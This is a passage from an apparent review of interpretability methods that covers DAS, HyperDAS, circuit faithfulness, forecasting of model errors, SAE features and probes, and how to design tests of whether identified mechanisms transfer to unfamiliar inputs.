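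*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second transformer to choose where to intervene. This transformer takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the original model's activations on both prompts, then selects the tokens and the subspace to swap. On RAVEL with Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS.

Sun and colleagues knew that such a powerful method could learn to pass the test without finding anything in the model. For instance, if it had access to the attribute queried in the base prompt, it could intervene only when the answer was supposed to change. They therefore withheld that information, and they also required the method to match tokens one to one at test time. One version scored about 94% on occupations when it could blend many tokens, but failed completely under the one-to-one rule.

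The method's high scores show that it can control the answer, but because it is so flexible, they are weaker evidence of where the model stores the information. The best version often read the attribute from the last token of a city's name in one prompt and wrote it to the token before that in the other. If a concept is stored in one place, the same place should work for both reading and writing. When Sun and colleagues trained the method to treat the two prompts alike, the average score fell to 76.9%, mainly because of verbs, though the score on cities rose slightly. In a late layer, the method intervened on punctuation, which was not previously known to store attributes.

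### Comparing the conditions

MIB compares different methods on the same new data, whereas Kumon and Yanaka compared the same methods on familiar and unfamiliar data. DAS can lose some of its effect on new sentences and still isolate a variable better than the alternatives. Training and testing conditions also differed in several ways.

| Test of DAS | Training data | Dimensions swapped | What was new | Result |
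|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap sentences (Kumon and Yanaka) | 400 examples | 1 of 2,048 | Words, template and construction | Weaker than with familiar words |
| Indirect objects (Mueller and colleagues) | About 30,000 pairs | 32 | Names, objects, places and templates | Lowest error of four methods |
| Position in colour questions (Mueller and colleagues) | About 300 pairs | 16 | Questions, in the same layout | 77% in Llama |
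| Carried digit (Mueller and colleagues) | About 30,000 pairs | 16 | Sums, in the same wordings | 54% in Llama, total failure on random pairs |
| Laureates' country of birth (Huang and colleagues) | Half of 600 people | 32 to 2,048 of 4,096 | People | 25% of swaps changed it |

The amount of training data cannot fully explain these results, since DAS did well with 300 pairs and badly with 30,000. It may still matter when the vocabulary changes. The indirect-object subspaces were trained on about 75 times as much data as Kumon and Yanaka's directions, and a larger sample with more names and templates should contain fewer accidental cues.

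Another possible reason is that a single direction is not enough, since every success in MIB used at least 16 dimensions. Using more dimensions does not guarantee success, though, as the laureate results show.

The kind of shift probably matters more. In RAVEL, new entities weakened DAS far more than new templates did. This supports the earlier suspicion that unfamiliar vocabulary, rather than the unfamiliar template, caused most of the drop in Kumon and Yanaka's experiment. The indirect-object result does not contradict this, because a signal such as "first or second", unlike a laureate's country of birth, does not depend on who the person is.

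Whether a filler is present is also independent of the particular words, so on this reasoning DAS should have transferred well in Kumon and Yanaka's study. Their training included no examples in which the source's answer was the wrong result, so a direction could succeed by carrying over anything that made that answer more likely. Such a direction fails on some of the training pairs in MIB's multiple-choice task, which pushes DAS towards the variable itself. None of these studies varied the training pairs while holding the dimensions, the layer and the test sentences fixed, so it is still unclear how much of the difference the training pairs explain.

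## Can identified mechanisms predict what a model does on unfamiliar inputs?

A researcher who understands a mechanism should be able to predict what the model will do on new data, including where it will make mistakes. Testing such predictions is different from checking whether an intervention still works on new data. Friedman and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that such predictions would be reliable when they simplified bracket-matching transformers and found that the simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar sequences but not on new ones. Researchers have since had more success predicting language models' errors from a single causal variable than from a whole circuit.

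### Two ways to forecast a mistake

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* whether a variable found on familiar prompts can help predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. For each of five tasks, they changed the prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate.

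| Task | What the model has to do | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Give the name that is not repeated | Names of ancient Chinese poets (98% to 83%); a reworded question (98% to 71%) |
| Prices | Say whether a price lies between two others | Another currency symbol (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| Cities | Name a city's country | A Japanese template (90% to 86%); example cities all from one country (90% to 78%) |
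| MMLU (exam questions) | Choose the right option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on (65% to 60%); an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" (65% to 55%) |
| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction not to reveal which book a passage is from | Longer passages (97% to 96%); a reworded question (97% to 92%) |

For each task, they took a hypothesis from earlier research about an important variable, such as the country a city is in or the position of the correct option. They used DAS to locate the variable in a subspace, using 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly, and then froze that subspace.

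Their main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose an unfamiliar prompt asks for the country of Cusco after giving two example cities in Suriname.

1. Run the model on this prompt. Record its answer and the part of the activation that holds the country.
2. Swap that part into several familiar prompts about other cities, all of which the model answered correctly.
3. Count how often the model now gives the answer it gave to the unfamiliar prompt.

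If the model answered "Peru" and the swaps also produce "Peru", the answer probably came through the usual variable, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. If the examples misled the model into answering "Suriname", the variable may still hold "Peru". In that case the swaps produce "Peru", which doesn't match the model's answer, so the method predicts a mistake. The researcher can make either prediction without knowing which country Cusco is in.

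Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't run the model on any further prompts. It trains a linear classifier to identify the variable's value from the frozen subspace, then uses the classifier's confidence in the most likely value to predict whether the model is right. For example, the model is probably right if the classifier gives Peru a probability of 0.95, and probably wrong if no country gets more than 0.4.

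Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that ignore causal role. One uses the probability the model assigns to its output. The other is a linear probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They also trained the same kind of probe at the location of the causal variable.

### How good were the forecasts?

The score (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. These are the results on familiar prompts.

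| Method | Indirect objects | Prices | Cities | MMLU | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Probe at last token | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Probe at causal variable | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Value probing | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

On most tasks, an ordinary probe does almost as well as counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts, but the differences are larger on unfamiliar ones. The next table covers seven of the ten changes. Its confidence column shows the best of four versions for each change, which favours that baseline.

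| Change | Model's confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices: other currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Cities: examples from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
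| MMLU: extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest score on eight of the ten changes. Its score also stayed high as the prompts got harder. When the example cities were all in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and both simulation and the best confidence score reached 0.93. When they were all in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score to 0.74, but simulation stayed at 0.93.

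The two probes differ only in where they read the activation, so comparing them shows whether causal location matters. The causal variable is at the last token for MMLU and Harry Potter, and the two probes score nearly the same on those tasks. The probe at the causal variable averages 0.81 over the six changes to the other three tasks, compared with 0.70 for the probe at the last token. This is good evidence that features the model uses are more reliable signals on new data.

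The evidence for value probing is much weaker. Value probing averages 0.75 over all ten changes, compared with 0.72 for the model's ordinary confidence, and it does worse than confidence on both changes to the city prompts. One possible reason is that a linear classifier can be very confident about an activation unlike any in its training data.

The nearly perfect scores on indirect objects should also be read with some caution. For this task, the method requires knowing which position the variable should encode, and Huang and colleagues allow this to be taken from either the prompt or the model's answer. Taking it from the prompt builds the correct answer into the forecast, and a researcher who already has the correct answer could just compare it with the model's. The city forecasts don't have this problem, because they use only the model's answer.

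A variable can pass intervention tests and still give poor forecasts. Forecasts generally improved as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early-layer representations controlled the output well but were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. The researchers attribute this to the model computing these representations easily even when it goes on to make a mistake.

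Predicting a model's behaviour doesn't always require causal evidence, either. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that fitted more than one rule. They found that observational tools could predict how the models behaved on out-of-distribution data.

### What this implies for DAS

Counterfactual simulation depends on a supervised method, so its success counts against any general claim that supervised methods fail to transfer. A DAS subspace trained on common American names gave excellent forecasts for the names of Chinese poets. The forecasts would have scored about 0.5 if the DAS subspaces had carried no usable information from unfamiliar prompts.

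The test was easier in one respect than Kumon and Yanaka's OOD test, in which both sentences were unfamiliar. Here, only the source prompt was unfamiliar, while the base prompts came from the distribution on which DAS was trained. The later layers therefore had to process the swapped variable only in the kind of prompt for which the subspace had been fitted.

The score depends on whether swaps succeed more often for right answers than for wrong ones, not on how often they succeed overall. A subspace could lose half its effect on new prompts and still give perfect forecasts if every right answer scored above every wrong one. The results are therefore compatible with the drop that Kumon and Yanaka observed. When a swap fails, we also can't tell from the forecast whether the model stopped using the variable or the subspace stopped capturing it.

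### Circuits that miss the model's errors

Researchers can also use a circuit to predict a model's answer to a new prompt by running the circuit alone. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. The original 26-head circuit, run with average activations replacing everything outside it, had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

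A circuit can score well on faithfulness without reproducing the model's mistakes, because faithfulness compares averages. Suppose a model gets 991 of 1,000 prompts right, with a logit difference of 3.5 on each, and the other nine wrong, with a difference of −0.5 on each. Its average is 3.464. If a circuit gives 3.5 on the same 991 prompts and 1 on the other nine, it reproduces none of the model's mistakes, but its average is 3.478, only 0.4% higher.

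The circuit predicts the model's choices less accurately than a rule that uses no interpretability. Combining the two agreement rates shows that the circuit matches the model on about 98.8% of prompts, while always predicting the correct name would match it on 99.1%. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's mistakes. The circuit reproduces only 15% of them, so it is strongly biased towards the correct name.

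Other ways of finding circuits didn't solve the problem. A circuit found by testing each connection with patching reproduced 11.8% of the errors, and circuits found by training on-off switches for the connections reproduced 11.4%. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 41.7%, but it had 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for patching and about 260 for the trained switches. All three methods aimed to match the model's whole output distribution instead of rewarding the correct answer.

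The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less well than right answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B on the harder ARC science questions, where the model got 38% of the discovery examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a search for an indirect-object circuit, giving mistakes half the total weight raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

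Models also tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had preferred by similar margins. On the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between right and wrong answers disappeared, with a circuit containing 2% of the connections reproducing 46.7% of the right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones. The gap hardly changed for the original indirect-object circuit, which reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones, so that circuit does lack something that produces the mistakes.

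### What the indirect-object circuit was missing

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the original circuit to find the missing parts. Each addition restored one attention head at one position in the sentence. They selected 63 and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 on which the model was wrong.

| Circuit | Model's errors reproduced | Agreement when the model is right |
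|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original, with its output shifted towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Random additions with a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so the selected additions did more than enlarge the circuit or make it favour the wrong name.

One group of mistakes involved the object being given. For "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model ranks "Courtney" above the correct name, "Sara". The restored heads carry information about the object, and this information changes the signal that steers the model away from the repeated name. The heads that copy names then attend more to "Courtney". Patching the changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered mistakes. When the researchers replaced the object information with information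 from the same sentence with "snack" as the object, the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of them.

A smaller group of mistakes involved the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, which makes it harder for later heads to retrieve. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. Some of these 35 also appeared under the other patch.

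The extended circuit predicts the model's errors better than the original circuit, but still imprecisely. Based on the agreement rates, when the extended circuit chooses the wrong name, the model also does so about 38% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes but lost agreement on 106 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

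These were ordinary mistakes on familiar templates, so the study doesn't show whether the additions would help on other kinds of prompt. The original circuit may well do badly on those, as it did on Nainani and colleagues' confusing prompts.

### Sparse autoencoder features and linear probes

Researchers may also want to know what a model represents about new text, such as whether a question has an answer. They can train a linear probe on the model's activations or look for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that is active in the right cases. Both methods can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A probe could detect every unanswerable question even if the information had no effect on the model's output and the model answered anyway. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need to intervene on the activations, as *MIB* does when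 it swaps SAE features.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested how well a probe and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features detect unanswerable questions in Gemma 2. They trained the probe and selected the features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, then tested both on other kinds of question, such as equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of celebrities and people with unfamiliar names.

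On new SQuAD questions, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%. Results on the other datasets were mixed. In layer 31, both did well on the equations. A few features did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Adding more features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

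SAEs learn their features without labels, but researchers still use labelled examples to choose among the features, of which there were about 131,000 here. Searching on narrow data can therefore lead to overfitting, as it can with DAS. In layer 20, the SAE had good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD selected different ones.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with probes trained on ordinary activations, using 113 classification datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. For eight of the datasets, they also tested the probes on shifted data, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The probes trained on ordinary activations generally did better on the shifted data.

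One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, and it did not activate on the French translation of the phrase. Here the search had selected a sensible feature, but the feature was narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms".

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features caused the drop in performance on shifted data by having another language model rank the selected features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on this data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. These gains are small compared with the drop, so most of it came from the relevant features. In the answerability study, by contrast, better features existed but the search missed them.

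### New combinations of familiar concepts

Probes may outperform SAE features when the language changes but still fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, attribute this failure to overlap between the directions that represent concepts. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, those directions cannot all be perpendicular, so one concept can interfere with the reading of another.

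Suppose an activation has two dimensions and represents three concepts, A, B and C, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and a probe has to detect whether A's strength is above 0.5. The training data contain A with B and B with C, but never A with C.

On these data, the first coordinate equals the strength of A whenever A is present and is never positive otherwise, so a probe that checks whether this coordinate exceeds 0.5 is always right. But if A has strength 0.9 and C has strength 1, the activation is (0.3, −0.8), and the probe wrongly classifies A as weak.

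The activation still contains the information. Someone who knew the three directions, and that at most two concepts are active with no negative strengths, could work out that the only combination that produces this activation is 0.9 of A and 1 of C. They would need a separate calculation for each input, because no single straight boundary works for every combination.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version with artificial data and up to 10,000 concepts. When they supplied the true directions, calculating the strengths separately for each input gave an accuracy of about 97% on new combinations at every size. When the method had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but did worse than the probe with many more concepts. SAEs did no better than linear probes. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the slower per-input calculation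 didn't help, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the slower method averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAE features. However, these test texts resembled the training texts, and no public benchmark holds out particular combinations of concepts in natural language. It is therefore still unknown whether this kind of failure is common in real language models.

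## How should a test of transfer be designed?

Many of the results so far have more than one possible explanation, usually because the new data differed from the old in several ways or because the methods served different purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, states that the field has no standard evaluation and that researchers often report results on selected examples or narrow distributions. Researchers can rule out many competing explanations by making a few decisions before running anything on the new data.

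### State what the claim covers

A test of transfer needs a claim written in advance, such as "in Pythia 1B, these three heads carry the presence of a filler in English sentences with an object gap". Without one, researchers can too easily explain away a failure by saying that the new sentences were never in scope.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, states such claims precisely, as claims about the average of a score over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The distribution of interventions covers which components the researcher swaps and which source they pair with each base.

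The choice of interventions can decide the result, so a faithfulness score reported without it can mislead. Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test then swapped each remaining unit between two images with a fixed probability. The simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when that probability was 0.1, but only 68.9% when it was 0.5.

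The claim should also name the models it covers. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that most circuit studies use one model, often at a single point in its training, so we don't know whether the circuit would exist if training had started from another random seed. A claim about language models in general needs tests on several models, though one is enough if the claim is only about that model, such as Pythia 1B.

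### Change one thing at a time

A test of transfer should have one condition with new words, one with new templates, and one with both. Suppose a direction scores 6.0 on familiar sentences, 5.0 with new words, 5.5 with new templates and 2.5 with both. New words alone lower the score by 1.0 and new templates alone by 0.5, so both together would lower it by 1.5 if the effects added up. The drop is instead 3.5. One explanation is that the direction works with either of two cues, so the score falls sharply only when both are missing.

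Other properties can change by accident. New nouns may be rarer than the old ones or split into more tokens, and a new template may put more words between the filler and the gap. Assigning words to the training and test sets at random, within bands of similar frequency and length, prevents most of these differences. Repeating the experiment with the two vocabularies swapped also helps, in case one is harder than the other.

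### Keep the sets apart

The researcher should divide the vocabulary between the two sets before generating any sentences, because checking only for repeated sentences would miss different sentences that share almost every word. All forms of a word should stay in the same set, so that "teacher" doesn't appear in one and "teachers" in the other. Templates should also be divided, especially so that the two sets don't share the words just before the model's prediction.

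Where the grammar allows it, the test should use output words that never appeared in training, so that a direction cannot succeed just by promoting familiar answers.

### Check that the model still does the task

Researchers should report the intact model's accuracy and its average preference for the right answer in every condition. If they drop pairs that the model gets wrong, they should state how many they dropped in each condition and give the results with and without those pairs.

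A test of transfer that reports a ratio should also report the raw effects. For one agreement sentence in GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 connections differed from the model by 27% of the model's effect, while some larger circuits differed by about 80 times that effect. Such extreme values came from sentences where the full model's effect was close to zero and the raw difference was usually small.

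### Fix everything before opening the test set

A transfer test needs a training set for fitting directions and scoring components, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set. Before looking at the test set, the researcher should fix the list of heads, the direction, the layer and token, the number of dimensions, the size of the circuit and the score that will count as a failure.

Reporting the best of several scores on the test data overstates the effect. Suppose a researcher tests six tokens at each of 16 layers, 96 places in all, and none has a real effect. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best will be about 0.5 on average. Arora and colleagues do a mild version of this in CausalGym, where each layer's score comes from whichever token does best on the 100 test examples. They choose the scores for their random directions in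 the same way, which at least makes the comparison fair.

Activation patching trains nothing, but the heads should still be chosen before testing on new data. If researchers patch every head again on the new data, they will always find some that score highly. To test whether the original finding transfers, they should patch only the heads identified on the old data and compare the effect with that of patching other heads from the same layers.

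### What each control can catch

Random directions and random circuits show how much effect an arbitrary intervention would have, but they are often too easy to beat. In an activation with 2,048 dimensions, a swap along a random direction typically moves the activation by about 2% of the distance between base and source. A stricter control uses random directions drawn from those along which activations vary most, or moves the activation as far as the trained swap does. A random circuit should have the same number of connections as the real one, taken from the same layers.

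Swapping the whole component provides a baseline for swapping only the learned direction. If both swaps lose half their effect on new sentences, the model probably relies less on that component for those sentences. If only the learned direction weakens, or if it has a large effect where the whole component has none, the direction itself is suspect.

Methods should also swap the same number of dimensions and train on the same examples, or the comparison will partly measure those differences. The flexibility of the map can also affect the comparison, since Sutter and colleagues could fit non-linear maps even to networks that do not solve the task.

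Arora and colleagues use control tasks to measure how much of an effect comes from this kind of flexibility. They keep the sentences of each task but replace the two answers with arbitrary words. In the gender task, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". The model would not normally answer "dog" after a sentence about a man, so any effect on the control task comes from the method. Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the control task, averaged here over the 29 tasks.

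| Method | Effect, Pythia 1B | Selectivity, Pythia 1B | Effect, Pythia 6.9B | Selectivity, Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has about three times the effect of a linear probe, but it is less selective in every model with at least 160 million parameters. In each layer, the selectivity score uses the token with the largest gap between the task with real answers and the task with arbitrary ones. So in Pythia 1B, DAS must have averaged at least 7.4 on the arbitrary answers at the places where it did best on the real ones.

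This control is a harder test for DAS than for the other methods. A probe never trains on the model's output, so it cannot adapt to "dog" and "give". A high control score shows that a large effect is weak evidence by itself, but it doesn't prove that the direction for the real task is wrong.

Arora and colleagues ran the control on sentences from the training templates. A transfer study should also run it on the new words and templates. If the control direction, trained on "dog" and "give", keeps as much of its effect there as the real direction does, successful transfer is not good evidence of a mechanism either.

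Running the method on an untrained model is another check. DAS had an effect in Pythia 1B before training, when the model could not have learned any grammar. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

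The paper acknowledges that beating an untrained model is a weak test and suggests other comparisons, such as resetting only some of the layers or using a partly trained copy of the model. For grammar, a copy saved just before the model learned the construction would be a demanding control, because it would already have learned a good deal about English words. This is easy to do with the Pythia models, whose developers released copies from throughout training.

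None of these controls shows that a component is specific to the task. Showing this requires a second task of similar difficulty that should not depend on the component.

### How uncertain is the result?

Suppose a swap succeeds on 40 of 50 independent pairs, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. The margin is larger for a comparison between two such sets. If the success rate is 80% on 50 pairs of familiar sentences and 70% on 50 pairs of new ones, the margin on the difference is 17 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 400 pairs in each set, the margin would be 6 points.

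Using each pair in both directions gives two results that share the same words and template, so it adds less evidence than doubling the number of pairs. Kumon and Yanaka's 50 pairs per test set give 100 results this way, and treating them as independent would reduce the margin of error from 11 points to 8. If success in one direction always meant success in the other, the margin would still be 11 points, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 10. The simplest remedy is to bootstrap whole pairs, so that both results from a pair stay together.

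The same problem affects templates, usually more severely. Suppose the true success rate varies across templates with a standard deviation of 15 points. A test on one new template then estimates the success rate for new templates in general with a margin of error of at least 29 points, however many sentences the test contains. Using ten templates would reduce the margin to about 9 points. Adding templates therefore improves this estimate more than adding sentences does.

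Circuits have a further source of uncertainty, because another sample of discovery prompts would give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. When they calculated exact patching scores in GPT-2, a connection's score varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

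Averaging removes much of this noise. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But circuit discovery then keeps the connections that score above a cut-off, and when many have similar scores, small errors determine which ones are kept.

When Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped the discovery prompts 100 times, pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits from fresh datasets of the same kind overlapped by 0.79, and those from paraphrased prompts by 0.80. They infer that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording. However, a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset. They also did not paraphrase the agreement task, so the average for paraphrased prompts omits it and covers a different set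 of tasks from the other averages.

The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. On a task about completing a range of years, two versions of the method gave circuits for Llama with 10 and 28 connections, sharing only three. Yet each circuit's prediction differed from the model's on about 20% of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, but their own circuits averaged well below that. Since circuits with different connections can work equally well, it would be better to bootstrap the transfer score too, by finding a circuit on each resampled discovery set, running it on the new prompts, and reporting the spread of scores.

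Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies a connection's total change in activation by an average gradient. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps and stays constant in the second, while the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 and CEAP gives 2, which is the true effect in this case. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but CEAP does not remove the differences between templates.

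Researchers who check their results as they go need wider intervals. An ordinary interval is designed for a number of tests fixed in advance, so it is too narrow if they stop once the result looks good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check the results. For 50 results scored between 0 and 1, the margin is 19 points for a simple guaranteed interval and 35 for the simplest confidence sequence.

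A version that adapts to the variation in the data needs far fewer prompts. Asiaee used it to establish that 13 heads in GPT-2 Small recover at least 90% of the model's behaviour on indirect objects, with 102 prompts instead of the 1,875 that the simple version needed. Anyone who scans many components also has to correct for the number scanned. For the 128 heads in Pythia 1B, the simplest correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by 128.

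These guarantees require scores with fixed limits, so Asiaee caps recovery at 100%. The cap would hide cases where a learned direction or circuit recovers more than that, which sometimes happens. A researcher who uses such a score should also report the uncapped average. A narrow interval also doesn't show that the score measures the right thing, as Asiaee acknowledges.

### Find out where a hypothesis holds

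An average of 60% could mean that a swap works moderately well on every input, or that it works perfectly on some inputs and fails on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish these cases.

1. Keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, using DAS or a whole-component swap.
3. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
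4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, using prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about one of them. They tested the hypothesis that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but most of the inputs in the main group asked about one of the first three statements or the last one. On new prompts, swaps between inputs that asked about those positions succeeded 90% of the time. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features picked out inputs on which swaps succeeded 98% of the time. Reporting that the hypothesis holds near the ends of the list is far more useful than reporting a low average.

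A group of inputs can also score well simply because its members share the same answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues tested a subspace that multi-task DAS had found for the language of a city. It succeeded on only 14.3% of held-out swaps, but on about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Two English-speaking cities have the same answer, so a swap that did nothing would pass. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. Anyone using the method should count only swaps that ought to change the answer.

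The search selects pairs that have already succeeded, so the groups need confirmation on new data. For a transfer test, a researcher could sort the validation inputs into groups, freeze the classifier, and use it to predict which test inputs the swap will work on. The number of swaps rises quickly with the number of inputs, since 200 inputs form 19,900 pairs and require 39,800 swaps. Li and colleagues tested their classifiers only on new inputs of the same kind, so it is not yet known whether the boundaries transfer to other kinds of input.

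### A worked design for filler-gap sentences

Kumon and Yanaka's comparison could be rerun to separate the explanations for DAS's lower scores. The heads should first be chosen again using only training sentences, because Kumon and Yanaka identified heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 from scores averaged over the familiar and unfamiliar test sets.

If the same three heads rank highest, every method works on their outputs at the last token, which contain 768 numbers in total.

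| Method | Dimensions swapped | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 768 | Nothing, once the heads are chosen |
| Mean difference | 1 | Which sentences have a filler |
| DAS | 1 | The model's answers after a swap |
| DAS | 8 | The model's answers after a swap |
| Random direction | 1, and a random subspace of 8 | Nothing |

The mean-difference direction is the average activation with a filler minus the average without one, scaled to unit length. Computing it requires labels but no training on the model's output, so comparing it with one-dimensional DAS isolates the effect of that training. The whole experiment should also run in the residual stream after layer 9, because DAS and activation patching disagreed more there than on individual heads.

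As in the original study, training leaves out each construction in turn. The sentences below show the test conditions when clefts are held out.

| Test condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Familiar words and template | The man knows [who/that] the teacher liked |
| New words | The pilot knows [who/that] the dancer praised |
| New template | The man knows [who/that] the teacher at the school liked |
| New words and template | The pilot knows [who/that] the dancer at the museum praised |
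| New construction | It was [the man/clear] that the teacher liked |

The output words must be chosen carefully, because a full stop is the natural continuation in most of the sentences with a gap. A direction that only promotes full stops could therefore succeed in almost every condition. One solution is to train on "." against "him" or "her", and to score the test sentences a second time on "yesterday" against "them". The researcher would first have to check that the intact model prefers "yesterday" to "them" after the sentences with a gap.

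Each condition should have about 250 independent pairs, which would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points at a success rate of 80%. In the new-template conditions, the pairs should be spread over at least ten templates. DAS should be run from ten random starts. Every method should be tested on the same pairs, which makes differences between methods easier to detect.

The main result is how much of its effect each method keeps, relative to the whole heads:

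retention = (method ÷ whole heads, on new sentences) / (method ÷ whole heads, on familiar sentences).

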